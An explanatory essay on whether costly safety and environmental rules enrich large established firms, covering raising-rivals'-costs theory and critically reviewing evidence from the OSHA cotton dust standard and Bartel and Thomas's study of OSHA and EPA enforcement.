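# Evidence that safety and environmental rules favoured large established firms, and what it implies for AI

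## How can a costly rule leave a regulated firm better off?

Governments regulate workplace safety, pollution and banking mainly to protect people from harm, but since the 1970s some economists have argued that regulation can also benefit the firms that pay to comply with it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that firms often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out or hold prices up. Later writers extended the argument to safety and environmental rules. They said the burden of such a rule can fall so unevenly that incumbents (the firms already established in the industry when the rule arrives) gain an advantage over smaller rivals, and sometimes end up richer than they would have been without the rule. People now make the same argument about the safety duties that governments place on developers of the most capable AI models.

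However, a firm that loses less from a rule than its rivals do is still worse off, and evidence of the smaller loss is often mistaken for evidence of a gain. Telling the two apart requires some economics, mostly about prices.

### Direct and indirect effects

Bartel and Thomas (1985) argued in *Predation through Regulation* that people assume all firms oppose regulation because they look at each firm in isolation. A rule's direct effect is the cost it imposes on a firm considered alone, such as a $50,000 filter that a factory has to buy. Its indirect effect is what the firm gains or loses because the rule burdens its rivals more or less than it burdens the firm. Suppose a rival factory needs a $200,000 filter for the same output, and raises its prices or closes as a result. The first factory can then charge more or gain customers, and if that is worth more than $50,000, the rule leaves it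 better off.

Bartel and Thomas listed several American rules for which earlier studies had found the indirect effect to be larger than the direct effect, including a safety standard for swimming pool slides and a limit on cotton dust in textile mills. Economists still dispute the cotton dust result.

### Why one rule weighs differently on different firms

The most common reason is compliance asymmetry, which means that a rule costs some firms more per unit of output than others, even when it is enforced equally. A yearly audit that costs $100,000 adds 10 cents a unit for a firm making a million units and $1 for a firm making 100,000. Size is only one source of these differences. Bartel and Thomas pointed out that unionised firms tended to have safer workplaces before any regulation, so a safety rule mostly forced their non-union competitors to catch up.

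Inspectors can also create an enforcement asymmetry by applying the same rule more strictly to some firms than to others. If they visit a small workshop every year and a large factory every five years, the workshop faces stricter enforcement. Bartel and Thomas reported that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforced its rules more intensively, per worker, against small and non-union firms. Enforcement can also favour small firms. Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013), in *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, suggested that inspectors may visit small plants so rarely that the plants can skip pollution control with little risk of discovery. Small plants might then pay less per unit on average than large ones, even if the small plants that comply pay more.

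Tiering, or statutory asymmetry, means writing lighter duties for firms below a size threshold into the rule itself. For example, a law might require a yearly safety report only from firms with more than 50 employees. Tiering usually favours small firms, and there is an efficiency case for it as well as a sentimental one. According to Becker and colleagues, William Brock and David Evans argued in 1985 that when compliance costs less per unit for large firms, a tiered rule can leave some people better off than a uniform rule would, and nobody worse off.

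Grandfathering favours age instead of size. It exempts existing plants or products from a standard that new ones must meet: an old power station keeps running as it is, while a new one next door has to install scrubbers. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, observed that American pollution standards had generally been far more stringent for new sources than for existing ones, which can even worsen pollution by keeping old, dirty plants in operation. The effect on newcomers is a barrier to entry. (Bartel and Thomas counted stricter standards for new plants as an enforcement asymmetry, although the difference lies in the text of the rule, so the labels do not match from one study to the next.)

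### Raising rivals' costs

An uneven burden explains why a rule hurts one firm less than another, but a firm gains outright only if its revenue rises by more than its costs. In most of the theory, the extra revenue comes from a higher price.

Antitrust courts had long worried about predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up and then recovers the money by charging more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm could do better by making its rivals' production more expensive. A rival with higher costs cuts its output quickly, so the large firm can raise its price or its market share at once. The strategy requires no period of losses and can be profitable even if the rival stays in business. One of their examples was a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.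 Another was an antitrust case in which, on one economist's reading, an industry-wide wage agreement hurt small, labour-intensive producers more than large firms that relied on machinery.

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Each small firm takes the market price as given and produces until the cost of one more unit equals that price. The dominant firm serves whatever demand the fringe leaves over. Now a rule raises the fringe's cost of producing one more unit. The fringe supplies less at any given price, more demand remains for the dominant firm, and it can sell its old output for more than before. If the dominant firm keeps its output fixed, the model gives:

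price rise = *m* ÷ (1 + *d* ÷ (*s* × *f*))

Here *m* is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), and *s* is the fringe's share of the market. When the price goes up by 1 percent, fringe output grows by *f* percent and purchases fall by *d* percent, so *d* is the price elasticity of demand. Suppose the fringe has half the market, *f* is 1 and the cost increase is $3. The price rises by $1.50 if demand responds little to price, with *d* at 0.5, but by only 50 cents if buyers have good alternatives and *d* is 2.5. If buyers can get all they want elsewhere at the old price, the price does not rise at all, and the dominant firm still has to pay its own compliance costs.

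The firm does not have to be dominant to benefit. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) used a more general version of the model to show that even a firm with no power over the market price can benefit, provided that its rivals' higher costs push that price up.

### The condition for an absolute gain

Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied this reasoning to government rules. A firm's profit is its output multiplied by the gap between the price and its average cost. So, if output stays the same, a rule raises the firm's profit only if it raises the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost.

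The condition is hard to judge from a firm's compliance budget because the price depends on the costs of the marginal producers, not on the firm's average cost. Marginal producers are those that only just find it worth supplying the market. If the rule makes their production more expensive, the price has to rise or they stop producing. If it burdens only a firm with a comfortable margin, the price doesn't change and that firm absorbs the cost. Salop and colleagues noted that potential entrants are also marginal producers, and that their whole average cost matters, including fixed costs, because they can still decide to stay out.

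Leone and Jackson (1981), in *The Political Economy of Federal Regulatory Activity*, illustrated the same point with a curve that ranks the plants of a hypothetical industry by compliance cost. Plants with 60 percent of the industry's capacity can comply for $1 a unit or less, while plants with another 10 percent would have to spend more than $5. If the price rises by $2, plants with close to 75 percent of capacity gain more in revenue than they spend on compliance. In a real industry, the result depends on the compliance costs of the marginal plants, which have the highest production costs. If their compliance costs are high, the rule creates new profits for the other plants, but if those costs are low, it reduces the profits the other plants already earned. Existing plants may also lose their initial gains over time, because the cost of building new plants under the rule eventually determines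 the price.

### Limits on output

In 1975, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described another way a rule can raise a firm's profits, even when it puts no rival at a disadvantage. Keohane and colleagues explain the logic. Suppose an industry has many identical firms, each selling 100 units at $10, which just covers average cost, so they all break even. The government caps each firm's pollution, and the only way to pollute less is to produce less, so each firm cuts back to 90 units. The smaller supply raises the price to, say, $11, while average cost rises to perhaps $10.20 at the lower output. Each firm now makes a profit of 80 cents a unit, or $72 in total.

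The legal cap raises the firms' profits as a cartel agreement would, and their customers pay for it through higher prices. The firms profit only if the cap is moderate, because a severe one pushes average cost above the new price. The profit also attracts new firms, which will compete it away unless something keeps them out, such as a stricter standard for new plants. Buchanan and Tullock used this argument to explain why industry prefers limits to pollution taxes. Under a tax, firms pay for their remaining pollution as well as for reducing the rest.

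The argument has held up as theory. Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, found an error in the original paper, but it was in a section about consumers choosing limits for themselves, which is separate from the argument about firms. Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick showed in 1982 that profits can rise even when firms can cut pollution without producing less, though only under certain conditions. Coggins, Goodkind and colleagues (2018), in *Price Effects, Inefficient Environmental Policy, and Windfall Profits*, added a second source of gain. When an emissions limit reduces output, it can also lower the price of a polluting input that the firms buy.

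### A worked example

Suppose a rule costs every firm in an industry $2 million a year for staff and audits, plus $1 per unit produced. One firm makes 10 million units a year and another makes 500,000. In the figures below, both firms' output stays constant.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 10 million units | 500,000 units |
| Yearly cost of the rule | $12 million | $2.5 million |
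| Cost per unit | $1.20 | $5.00 |
| Change in profit if the price rises by $1.50 | gain of $3 million ($0.30 per unit) | loss of $1.75 million ($3.50 per unit) |
| Change in profit if imports hold the rise to $0.50 | loss of $7 million ($0.70 per unit) | loss of $2.25 million ($4.50 per unit) |

With the larger price rise, the big firm has an absolute gain, because it is more profitable with the rule than without it. With the smaller one, it loses $7 million, more in total than its small rival, and would have good reason to oppose the rule. But it loses much less per unit than the rival does, so it still has a relative advantage. The gap between the two firms is $3.80 a unit whatever the price. A researcher who knew only the compliance costs could therefore establish the relative advantage, but not whether the rule left the large firm better or worse off.

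The rule adds only $1 to the cost of producing one more unit, so in a competitive market with the same firms, the price would rise by at most $1 and the large firm would lose. A rise of $1.50 would require other firms to close, or never open, because they cannot cover the $2 million. Early formal work on raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, but a fixed compliance cost can benefit a large firm only by reducing the number of competitors in this way.

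The table holds output constant, which makes the arithmetic simpler but less realistic. Given the new price, a firm that could adjust its output would do at least as well as the table shows. The large firm might expand, and the small one might close, which would limit its loss to the profit it had been earning.

### What a study would have to measure

To show a relative advantage, a study needs the cost the rule adds per unit of output for large and small firms in the same industry. That figure has to exclude what the firms would have spent anyway, and the study should include firms that closed, because their costs may have been the highest. Without cost data, a study can look at how many small and large firms survive, or how their market shares change, and compare the results with industries or periods the rule did not affect.

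To show that a rule left large firms better off in absolute terms, a study has to estimate what they would have earned without it. One way is to separate the rule's effect on price from those of fuel costs, demand and imports, and compare it with the large firms' own cost per unit. Another is to compare profits across industries that face more and less regulation. A third is an event study, which infers the expected effect on profit from share price movements around news of the rule. A larger market share doesn't show an absolute gain, because the market may have become less profitable. Profits alone can understate the gain, because unions may win part of it for their members, so Bartel and Thomas measured wages as well.

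### Gain, harm and motive

Proof that incumbents gained from a rule would not show that the rule was bad. Salop and colleagues stressed that a regulation can raise both consumer welfare and the profits of a group of producers. Cleaner air or fewer injuries may be worth more than the extra money buyers pay. Bartel and Thomas, who used the word "predation" in their title, conceded that their case was, strictly speaking, incomplete because they had not attempted the full comparison of social costs and benefits needed to show harm to consumers.

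A gain from a rule does not show that the incumbents asked for it. But if a rule could not plausibly have raised a firm's profits, Salop and colleagues reasoned, we can reject the theory that the firm sought it to raise them. They also considered an extreme case in which the winners must outbid the losers to get a rule adopted. In the worked example, the large firm stands to gain $3 million, so it could outbid one small rival with $1.75 million to lose, but not two with a combined $3.5 million to lose.

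Keohane and colleagues judged that there was almost no direct evidence of what firms lobbied for, and the cases they gathered conflict. Large refineries that could remove lead from petrol cheaply supported the American programme to phase it out, while small refineries fought it in court. DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries backed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, largely because they were best placed to develop substitutes. But Leone and Jackson found that in congressional votes on water pollution, legislators with a paper producer in their district voted against controls whether that producer stood to gain or lose against its competitors.

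## Did the cotton dust standard benefit large textile firms?

The limit on cotton dust in American textile mills is one of the best-known supposed cases of a safety rule enriching the firms it regulated, and Bartel and Thomas included it in their list. The claim goes back to Maloney and McCormick's *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982), which used share prices. Two later studies of share prices point the other way, and the better documented one uses much more detailed data. Large mills may well have coped better than small ones, but the evidence that the rule made them richer is poor.

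### The rule and the court case

Workers who breathe cotton dust for years can develop byssinosis, or brown lung, which often begins with a tight chest on Mondays and can end in permanent disability. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, or one in 12, had the most disabling form, according to estimates cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc., et al. v. Donovan* (1981). OSHA's cotton dust standard, issued in June 1978, limited the eight-hour average of dust in the air to 200 micrograms per cubic metre in yarn making, 750 in weaving and 500 in other cotton processing. The previous limit was based on a different measure of dust, but in many operations it was equivalent to roughly 500 micrograms under the new measure.

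Mills had four years to comply, mainly by installing ventilation and changing routines such as floor sweeping, and had to provide respirators in the meantime. They also had to measure the dust, give workers yearly medical examinations, train them and post warning signs. OSHA put the total cost at $656.5 million, of which $543 million was for engineering controls in textile mills and only $7 million for monitoring, medical checks and similar duties. Most of the expected cost was therefore for equipment. A mill with more machines needs more equipment, so little of the expected cost was the fixed kind that weighs most on small firms.

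Large firms still had two likely advantages, easier access to money and a head start. The Research Triangle Institute, a contractor for OSHA, studied how companies would finance a stricter version of the rule costing $2.7 billion. It expected financing difficulties in two of six types of yarn production, and found that these shrank as companies got larger. At Burlington Industries, one of the largest textile companies, 28 percent of work areas were already below 200 micrograms before OSHA issued the final rule, and 66 percent were at or below 500. OSHA expected some marginal employers to close instead of complying.

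Congress had foreseen some of this when it passed the law that created OSHA, and it made small businesses eligible for government loans to meet the new standards. It also intended the law to affect competition indirectly, by stopping careless employers from undercutting careful ones. A Senate report argued that many small firms could afford to invest in safety only if their competitors had to do the same.

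The industry nevertheless fought the rule. Twelve manufacturers and a trade association of about 175 companies argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. (Unions had also challenged the rule, because they thought it too lax.) In June 1981 the Supreme Court sided with OSHA by five votes to three. It held that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it told OSHA to protect workers' health as far as feasible. The Court rejected only one provision, a wage guarantee for workers who changed jobs because they could not wear a respirator, since OSHA had not explained how the guarantee would protect health.

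### How an event study works

A share's price depends on the profits that investors expect, so it moves when they learn something new, often years before the effect appears in a company's accounts. Maloney (2000), in *Event Studies*, a set of teaching notes, uses regulation as the opening example: if a rule will raise the profits of certain firms, their share prices should rise while the government is drawing it up. But shares also move for many other reasons, and an event study tries to remove those. It usually has five steps:

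1. Choose the dates on which investors learned something about the rule.
2. Take an ordinary period and estimate how each firm's share normally moves with the market. The usual formula is: expected return = *a* + *b* × market return, where *a* and *b* are estimates for that firm.
3. Subtract the expected return from the actual return on the chosen dates. The remainder is the abnormal return. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.2, and the share falls by 2 percent on a day when the market rises by 1 percent, the abnormal return is −3.2 percent.
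4. Average the abnormal returns across the firms and add them up over the dates.
5. Compare the total with the swings these shares have at ordinary times, to see whether chance could explain it.

The choice of dates matters most when investors have long expected a rule. Suppose a textile share would be worth $100 without the dust standard and $80 with it. On the day before the Supreme Court rules, investors think the standard has an 80 percent chance of surviving, so the share trades at $84. The Court upholds the standard and the price falls to $80. A researcher who looks only at that day finds a loss of $4, although the standard has cost shareholders $20, because the price had already fallen by $16.

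Investors had many earlier chances to learn about the cotton dust standard. A government health institute recommended a stricter limit in 1974. OSHA proposed one in December 1976 and issued the final version in June 1978, and an appeals court upheld most of it in 1979. The Supreme Court took the case in 1980 and decided it in 1981. Some doubt remained even then, because OSHA re-evaluated the standard in 1981 and 1982 (National Cotton Council, *Cotton Regulatory Update*, 1986) and did not publish the revised version until December 1985. That version exempted knitting, cotton grading and cotton warehousing (OSHA, 1985).

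Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined 20 major changes in American regulation since 1887 and found that event studies were surprisingly bad at detecting their effects. Where it was unclear when investors had changed their expectations, they had generally done so before the formal announcements. If stock prices don't react to such an announcement, that is therefore weak evidence that the rule had no effect.

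A monthly stock return mixes one day's news about a rule with about 20 trading days of other news, such as changes in cotton prices and wages. Daily returns avoid most of that noise if the researcher has the right date.

Even a well-measured share-price reaction shows only what investors expected, and they can be wrong. *Anticipated versus Realized Benefits*, a study of a change in American trade law, found that share prices were a poor predictor of the benefits individual firms later received.

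### What share prices showed

According to Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, Maloney and McCormick examined the monthly returns of 14 textile firms over 12 months, focusing on 1980, the year the standard came into effect. They found positive abnormal returns both for cotton firms and for firms that used synthetic fibres.

The result for synthetic fibres seems to fit the theory. Machines that process only synthetics produce no cotton dust and needed no new controls, so synthetic-fibre firms could gain if cotton cloth became more expensive. But share prices in both groups would also have risen if 1980 had been a better year for textiles than investors expected. A sample of 14 firms does little to rule this out, because news about the industry moves all of their shares at once.

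The timing also makes the rise in textile shares hard to interpret. Investors had known about the standard since at least 1978, and in 1980 it became less secure when the Supreme Court agreed to hear the industry's challenge. If shares rose partly because investors hoped the Court would strike the standard down, the rise would be a sign that they expected it to hurt the firms.

Maloney and McCormick's second test, on metal smelters, may support their general theory, but it is not evidence of how the dust standard affected textile mills.

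Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, used daily returns and 17 events from the standard's history. No single event moved textile share prices by more than chance could explain. Together, the events suggested that investors expected the standard to harm the industry or leave it unaffected. The study's best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value. Larger cotton firms had no advantage over smaller ones, which directly contradicted Maloney and McCormick.

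Feroz and colleagues cite only the estimate that cotton firms lost 23 percent of their value, which makes the result sound firmer than it was. That figure is the best single estimate in a wide range, from a loss too small to distinguish from zero to one in line with OSHA's original cost estimate. We can't be confident that the firms lost that much, or even that they lost anything, but the study they cite doesn't support the idea that the firms gained.

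A third study, Freedman and Stagliano's *Differences in Social‐Cost Disclosures* (1991), examined the effect of the Supreme Court's ruling. It found that cotton textile firms' risk-adjusted returns fell when investors learned that OSHA would enforce the standard. The fall was smaller for companies that had already published figures on what compliance might cost them, presumably because their shareholders had taken some of the loss before the ruling, as in the example of the $84 share.

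All three studies are limited to companies with publicly traded shares. Even the "smaller" cotton firms in Hughes and colleagues' sample were large enough to be listed, and the data did not include a family mill that could not get a loan for new ventilation. Listed companies may therefore have done better than unlisted ones without the study detecting it. This limitation matters less for whether large textile companies gained in absolute terms, because their own share prices should have risen if the standard had made them more profitable.

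### Could the price of cloth have risen enough?

A large mill could gain from the standard only if the price of its cloth rose more than its cost per unit did. Hughes and colleagues doubted that prices had risen much, because indirect evidence suggested that foreign suppliers would sell much more cloth in the United States if the price there rose.

OSHA does not regulate foreign mills. If foreign mills can supply as much as buyers want at close to the old price, even large American mills cannot raise prices much and have to absorb most of their compliance costs. When small American mills close, their customers can switch to foreign suppliers instead of the large American mills.

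The argument assumes that foreign mills were free to sell more cloth in the United States, but in the 1970s international agreements restricted textile imports. The Research Triangle Institute concluded that these agreements had largely suppressed the effect of small price differences between American and foreign cloth. Once a country has used up its quota, a higher American price brings in no more of its cloth, so the costs of American mills matter again.

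In the Institute's estimates, the rule's effect on profits depended heavily on prices. Under the stricter version of the rule, yarn producers would have needed price increases of between 0.22 and 6.25 cents per dollar of sales, depending on the type of production, to maintain their return on investment. If prices did not rise at all, one of the six types of production would lose money and the others would return between 1.4 and 3.9 percent, compared with an average of 4.1 percent before the rule. The Institute expected that prices would eventually rise enough for revenues to cover costs. That would have protected the industry's profits without necessarily making large firms more profitable than before.

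Feroz and colleagues describe foreign competition as increasingly stiff in the years after the standard, which suggests that the trade agreements left room for imports to grow. This favours Hughes and colleagues' account, although a direct estimate of the standard's effect on cloth prices would be much better evidence than an inference from imports.

### Which firms survived

Feroz and colleagues used company accounts instead of share prices. For firms in a commercial database of listed companies, they compared each year's revenue from 1974 to 1991 with the assets, shareholders' equity and costs needed to produce it. Their method, data envelopment analysis, identifies the years with the best combinations and scores each year by how much its figures would have to change for it to join or leave that group. A higher score means the year was more securely efficient. The method also gives credit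 for years in which results held up against heavy imports.

Average scores were close to zero before 1981 and higher afterwards, especially for large firms. Feroz and colleagues concluded that the standard forced out firms that could not invest in modern machinery or withstand imports, and benefited the survivors. They also counted how many firms of each size remained. In the table, "large" firms are those with more assets than the average firm that year.

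| Listed firms | 1974 | 1991 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large textile firms | 21 | 16 | −24% |
| Small textile firms | 81 | 46 | −43% |
| Large clothing firms | 27 | 14 | −48% |
| Small clothing firms | 98 | 53 | −46% |

The clothing figures make it harder to believe that the standard gave large textile firms a relative advantage, as the textile figures alone suggest. Feroz and colleagues treated both industries as regulated, but the standard, OSHA's *Cotton dust*, covers dust only up to the weaving or knitting of fabric and excludes the handling of woven or knitted materials. A company that cut and sewed finished cloth therefore had little or nothing to comply with. This makes the clothing firms closer to a comparison group than to a second regulated industry, although not a clean one, since they bought cloth from the mills and had import problems of their own.

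On this comparison, small firms disappeared slightly faster in clothing, where the standard barely applied, than in textiles. The remaining evidence that the standard favoured large firms is that large textile firms survived better than small ones, but this depends on very few companies. Five of the 21 large firms disappeared from the count. If four more had, the fall would have been 43 percent, the same as for small firms. Companies could also leave the count without closing, by merging or moving into another line of business.

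The efficiency scores have a similar problem. Clothing firms' scores also rose after 1981, and in that period the gap between large and small firms was wider in clothing (0.054 against 0.003) than in textiles (0.036 against 0.019). The textile average also depends heavily on 1991. For the 28 textile firms in the database throughout, the average score after the ruling was 0.032, but it would be about 0.015 without that year. Because the method gives higher scores when imports are high, and imports were growing, scores would tend to be higher in later years even if the standard had no effect.

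Feroz and colleagues acknowledged that the yearly scores were too closely related for any of the usual tests of statistical significance to be valid. They also had no data on how the cotton dust standard had affected the firms that left. They had no unregulated group for comparison, so they could not separate the standard's effects from those of everything else that happened to American textiles in the 1980s.

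Figures that include unlisted firms point the other way, at least for the smallest ones. OSHA's review of the standard, *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (2000), reported that the number of establishments with fewer than 20 employees in the industries that use cotton rose 21 percent between 1977 and 1992. OSHA concluded that the standard had not significantly harmed small businesses. However, the agency was assessing its own rule, and some of the new establishments might have handled only synthetics. The review also used an official definition of a small business so broad that such firms accounted for $36.5 billion of the roughly $40 billion in sales in 1998.

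### Lower costs and a change of sides

Viscusi (1984), in *Cotton dust regulation*, found that the cotton dust standard had improved workers' health about as much as expected, at a far lower cost than forecast. OSHA later put the capital cost at $153 million in 1977 dollars, compared with its forecast of $550 million. Mills had bought more productive equipment, such as automated cotton-bale openers and air-jet looms, instead of adding ventilation to old machines. The share of cotton textile workers with byssinosis fell from an estimated 12 percent just before the standard to under 1 percent.

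Investors who lowered the share prices of cotton firms were relying on forecasts of compliance costs that turned out to be several times too high, so the firms probably lost less than investors expected. The low cost of compliance also weakens the argument that large firms gained at small firms' expense. If small mills could comply cheaply too, the standard did less to raise their costs.

Some people argued that the standard benefited mills for reasons unrelated to their rivals. According to Feroz and colleagues, Eric Frumin used data on seven firms to argue, in a 1983 report for the textile workers' union, that the standard had pushed mills into investments that raised their profits. Productivity in the industry grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1972 to 1979 and by 3.5 percent a year from 1979 to 1991, and OSHA gave the standard part of the credit. It is hard to say how much it deserves, because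 a banker who specialised in textiles had testified during the original hearings that mills were already modernising. The standard may have sped up purchases that many of them would have made anyway.

Viscusi thought that the standard still cost far more than its health benefits were worth, and that there were much cheaper ways to get similar results. Viscusi also observed that large firms now seemed to have a vested interest in keeping it. Their industry had fought the standard all the way to the Supreme Court, so their change of sides could be taken as a sign that Maloney and McCormick had been right.

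But a firm can lose from a rule and still want to keep it. Suppose a large mill spends $10 million on new equipment to comply, and the rule then raises prices enough to bring in an extra $6 million over the following years. The mill has lost $4 million, so it was right to oppose the rule. Once it has bought the equipment, though, repeal would not return the $10 million, and would take away the $6 million by letting competitors sell cloth without making the same investment. The mill can therefore want to keep the rule for the advantage it gives over firms that have yet to comply, even if every mill would have been richer had OSHA never issued the standard. When OSHA reviewed the standard in 1998, all the commenters, including employers and trade associations, wanted to keep it.

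## Did OSHA and EPA enforcement shift profits and wages toward large firms?

The evidence on cotton dust covers one rule and a limited number of listed companies. Bartel and Thomas looked for the same pattern across American manufacturing in the 1970s, under both OSHA and Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. They concluded in their 1985 working paper, *Predation through Regulation* (published in a journal in 1987), that large, unionised firms in the north were "clearly gaining wealth" at the expense of small, non-union firms in the south and west.

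Their estimates support this more strongly for wages than for profits, and for unionised firms than for large ones. In an industry with average unionisation and an average share of its jobs in the North, more regulation meant lower profits whatever the plants' size.

### How the study worked

Bartel and Thomas had yearly figures for about 120 manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978, or roughly 600 observations. The industries were fairly narrow, such as rubber and plastic footwear. For each one, they estimated how profits changed with the cost of regulation, and whether the change depended on three features: the average size of a plant, the share of workers with a union contract, and the share of jobs in the Northeast and Midwest (the "north" from here on). Their equation amounts to this:

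profit = *a* + *R* × (*b* + *s* × size + *u* × union share + *n* × northern share) + other influences

*R* is the cost of regulation, and the expression in brackets is the effect of one more unit of it. They expected the direct effect, *b*, to be negative. They expected *s*, *u* and *n* to be positive, because each feature should give firms an advantage over their rivals.

If *s* is positive, regulation favours large plants relative to small ones, but it may still lower the large plants' profits. Suppose *b* is −10 and the other two features play no role. If *s* is 0.04, a unit of regulation lowers profits by 9.2 where plants have 20 workers and by 2 where they have 200. If *s* is 0.1, it lowers profits by 8 where plants have 20 workers and raises them by 10 where they have 200.

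Bartel and Thomas measured EPA costs with a Census Bureau survey of what plants spent on running their pollution controls. Nothing as detailed existed for OSHA, so they used its fines for safety violations. They assumed that the three features mattered in the same proportions for both agencies, so they could not have found, for example, that size helped firms cope with OSHA but not with the EPA.

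The usual argument that regulation favours large firms is that they can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more output. Location also mattered, because the EPA set stricter standards for new plants and for plants in areas where the air was already cleaner than the law required. Both policies put more of the burden on the south and west, even though northern plants tended to be older and smaller, and so more expensive to bring up to standard.

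They ran a second version of the equation with average pay in place of profit, in case workers had captured some of the gains.

### What they found

When Bartel and Thomas left out the three features, more regulation was associated with clearly lower profits and slightly higher pay, although the pay result could have been due to chance. The results below include the features, and each row varies one while keeping the other two at their averages. Those averages were 111 workers per plant (maximum 521), 44 percent unionised (maximum 90) and 43 percent northern (maximum 94).

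| Effect of regulation on | Feature varied | At zero | At the average | At the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Plant size | −1.78 | 2.04 | 5.57 (recalculated: 16.2) |
| Pay | Union share | −2.03 | 2.04 | 6.22 |
| Pay | Northern share | −4.51 | 2.04 | 9.88 |
| Profit | Plant size | −0.146 | −0.033 | −0.056 (recalculated: −0.56) |
| Profit | Union share | −0.193 | −0.033 | 0.131 |
| Profit | Northern share | −0.128 | −0.033 | 0.078 |

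At the average level of OSHA fines, the 2.04 means pay was about 0.8 percent higher, and the −0.033 means the return on assets was about 1.3 percent lower.

Two entries for the largest plants do not follow from the coefficients printed in the working paper. The wage figure should be about 16.2. The profit figure should be about −0.56, so the printed −0.0560 probably has a misplaced decimal point. Neither correction changes a sign. Bartel and Thomas wrote that location had the largest effect on pay, with a difference of 5.4 percent between the least and most northern industries. With the corrected wage figure, plant size made a bigger difference, 6.7 percent between the smallest and largest plants. The corrected profit figure would mean that the largest plants lost the most, but I would not read much into it. Plants in about nine-tenths of the sample averaged 205 workers or fewer, so the estimate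 at 521 workers is mostly extrapolation.

Plant size made little difference to how regulation affected profits. When Bartel and Thomas assumed that each extra worker had the same effect, they could not distinguish the effect of size from zero. When they let the effect level off, they found weak evidence that profits held up better as plants grew, up to a point. They put that point at 205 workers, although the printed coefficients imply a figure closer to 170. Even at that size, the estimated effect of regulation on profits is about −0.02, which is close enough to zero to leave room for a small gain but is hardly evidence of one. A plant with 170 workers is also smaller than what most people have in mind when they argue that regulation favours big business.

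Unionisation and location did produce absolute gains in profit. On the printed coefficients, an industry with average-sized plants and an average share of its jobs in the north saw profits rise once more than about 54 percent of its workers were unionised. An industry with average-sized plants and average unionisation saw profits rise once about 58 percent of its jobs were in the north.

Plant size mattered more for pay than for profits. With the other features at their averages, regulation was associated with higher pay where plants had more than about 52 workers. Higher pay is a cost to the employer, so it supports the theory only if the money came from extra revenue the rules created. Bartel and Thomas thought it did, and suggested that workers may have taken most of the windfall. That would explain why size had so little effect on profits, though they thought poor profit data could also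 be the reason. But some of the extra pay may have been compensation for risk, because dangerous industries probably attract more fines, employers often have to pay more for dangerous work, and the wage equation had no measure of injuries.

### Why unionised firms were supposed to gain

Unions had often bargained for safer workplaces before any rule required them, so the cost of a new rule fell mainly on their employers' non-union competitors. In *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries*, Bartel and Thomas (1982) compared OSHA to a minimum wage because it protected what unions had already won. They found that OSHA inspected unionised industries less than others, although they had expected the opposite because organised workers have more political influence. They took this as a sign that OSHA was helping unionised firms by putting pressure on their competitors.

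The same study gives some reason to doubt that unionised firms were already compliant. Once other differences were taken into account, fines per inspection were no lower in unionised industries, and those industries lost slightly more workdays to injuries. The argument could still be right, because workers in dangerous jobs may be more likely to form unions, and Bartel and Thomas acknowledged that unionisation and injuries might each affect the other. But if unionised plants were no closer to meeting the standards, their higher profits under regulation need another explanation.

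### Problems with the evidence

The theory is about large and small firms competing in the same industry, but the data are industry averages. An industry with ten plants of 100 workers each has the same average plant size as an industry with one plant of 820 workers and nine of 20. The equation therefore treats the two alike, although only the second has a large firm that could profit from its small rivals' higher costs. If the large plant gained and the nine small ones lost, the industry average could hide both changes. The averages also describe plants rather than companies, so a national company with many small plants looks small.

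Fines are a poor measure of the cost of complying with OSHA, because a factory that spends nothing on safety may pay more in fines than one that spends $1 million. Bartel and Thomas cited an estimate that complying with OSHA's rules cost $3.7 billion nationally in 1976. That year, OSHA's safety fines on manufacturers in the 22 states they studied, which had about a third of the country's jobs, came to only about $2.3 million in 1972 dollars. The EPA figures are better because they measure actual spending.

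Profit was also hard to measure. Bartel and Thomas took each industry's revenue, subtracted materials and labour, and divided the result by the value of its buildings and machines. The result still included advertising, research and the cost of capital, which is why the average "return" was 87 percent. They tried to adjust for some of these expenses in the equation, but they called the profit data inferior and suggested giving more attention to wages. That is reasonable, but the claim that firms gained still depends on the profit data.

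Higher profits may also have attracted more enforcement. Bartel and Thomas argued in a 1982 study that OSHA won political support by shifting wealth from firms to workers, and they found weak evidence that it inspected profitable industries more often. In their later equation, they assumed that regulation affects profits but not the reverse.

The result for location has its own problem because the equations also include the share of jobs in the South, which overlaps heavily with the northern share. When Bartel and Thomas added the three features, the estimated pay gap for a wholly southern industry jumped from about 1 percent of average pay to 13 percent. A change that large suggests that the equation did not cleanly separate the effects of regulation from ordinary regional differences.

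### Did OSHA inspect small firms more heavily?

Bartel and Thomas's claim about enforcement depends on counting inspections per worker. In their 1982 study (published as a journal article in 1985), industries with larger plants had more inspections per plant, but inspections rose more slowly than the number of workers per plant. Their estimate implies that if OSHA visited 30 percent of plants with 100 workers in a year, it would visit about 20 percent of otherwise similar plants with 50. That is three visits per 1,000 workers at the larger plants and four at the smaller ones.

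Which figure matters depends on whether the burden of an inspection grows with the size of the plant. If a visit takes two days of a manager's time at any plant, the smaller plant loses more time per worker. But if the main expense is fixing machines, and larger plants have more of them, the relevant figure is the chance of a visit, which was higher for larger plants. The same figures could therefore support the opposite conclusion, that OSHA was stricter with large plants.

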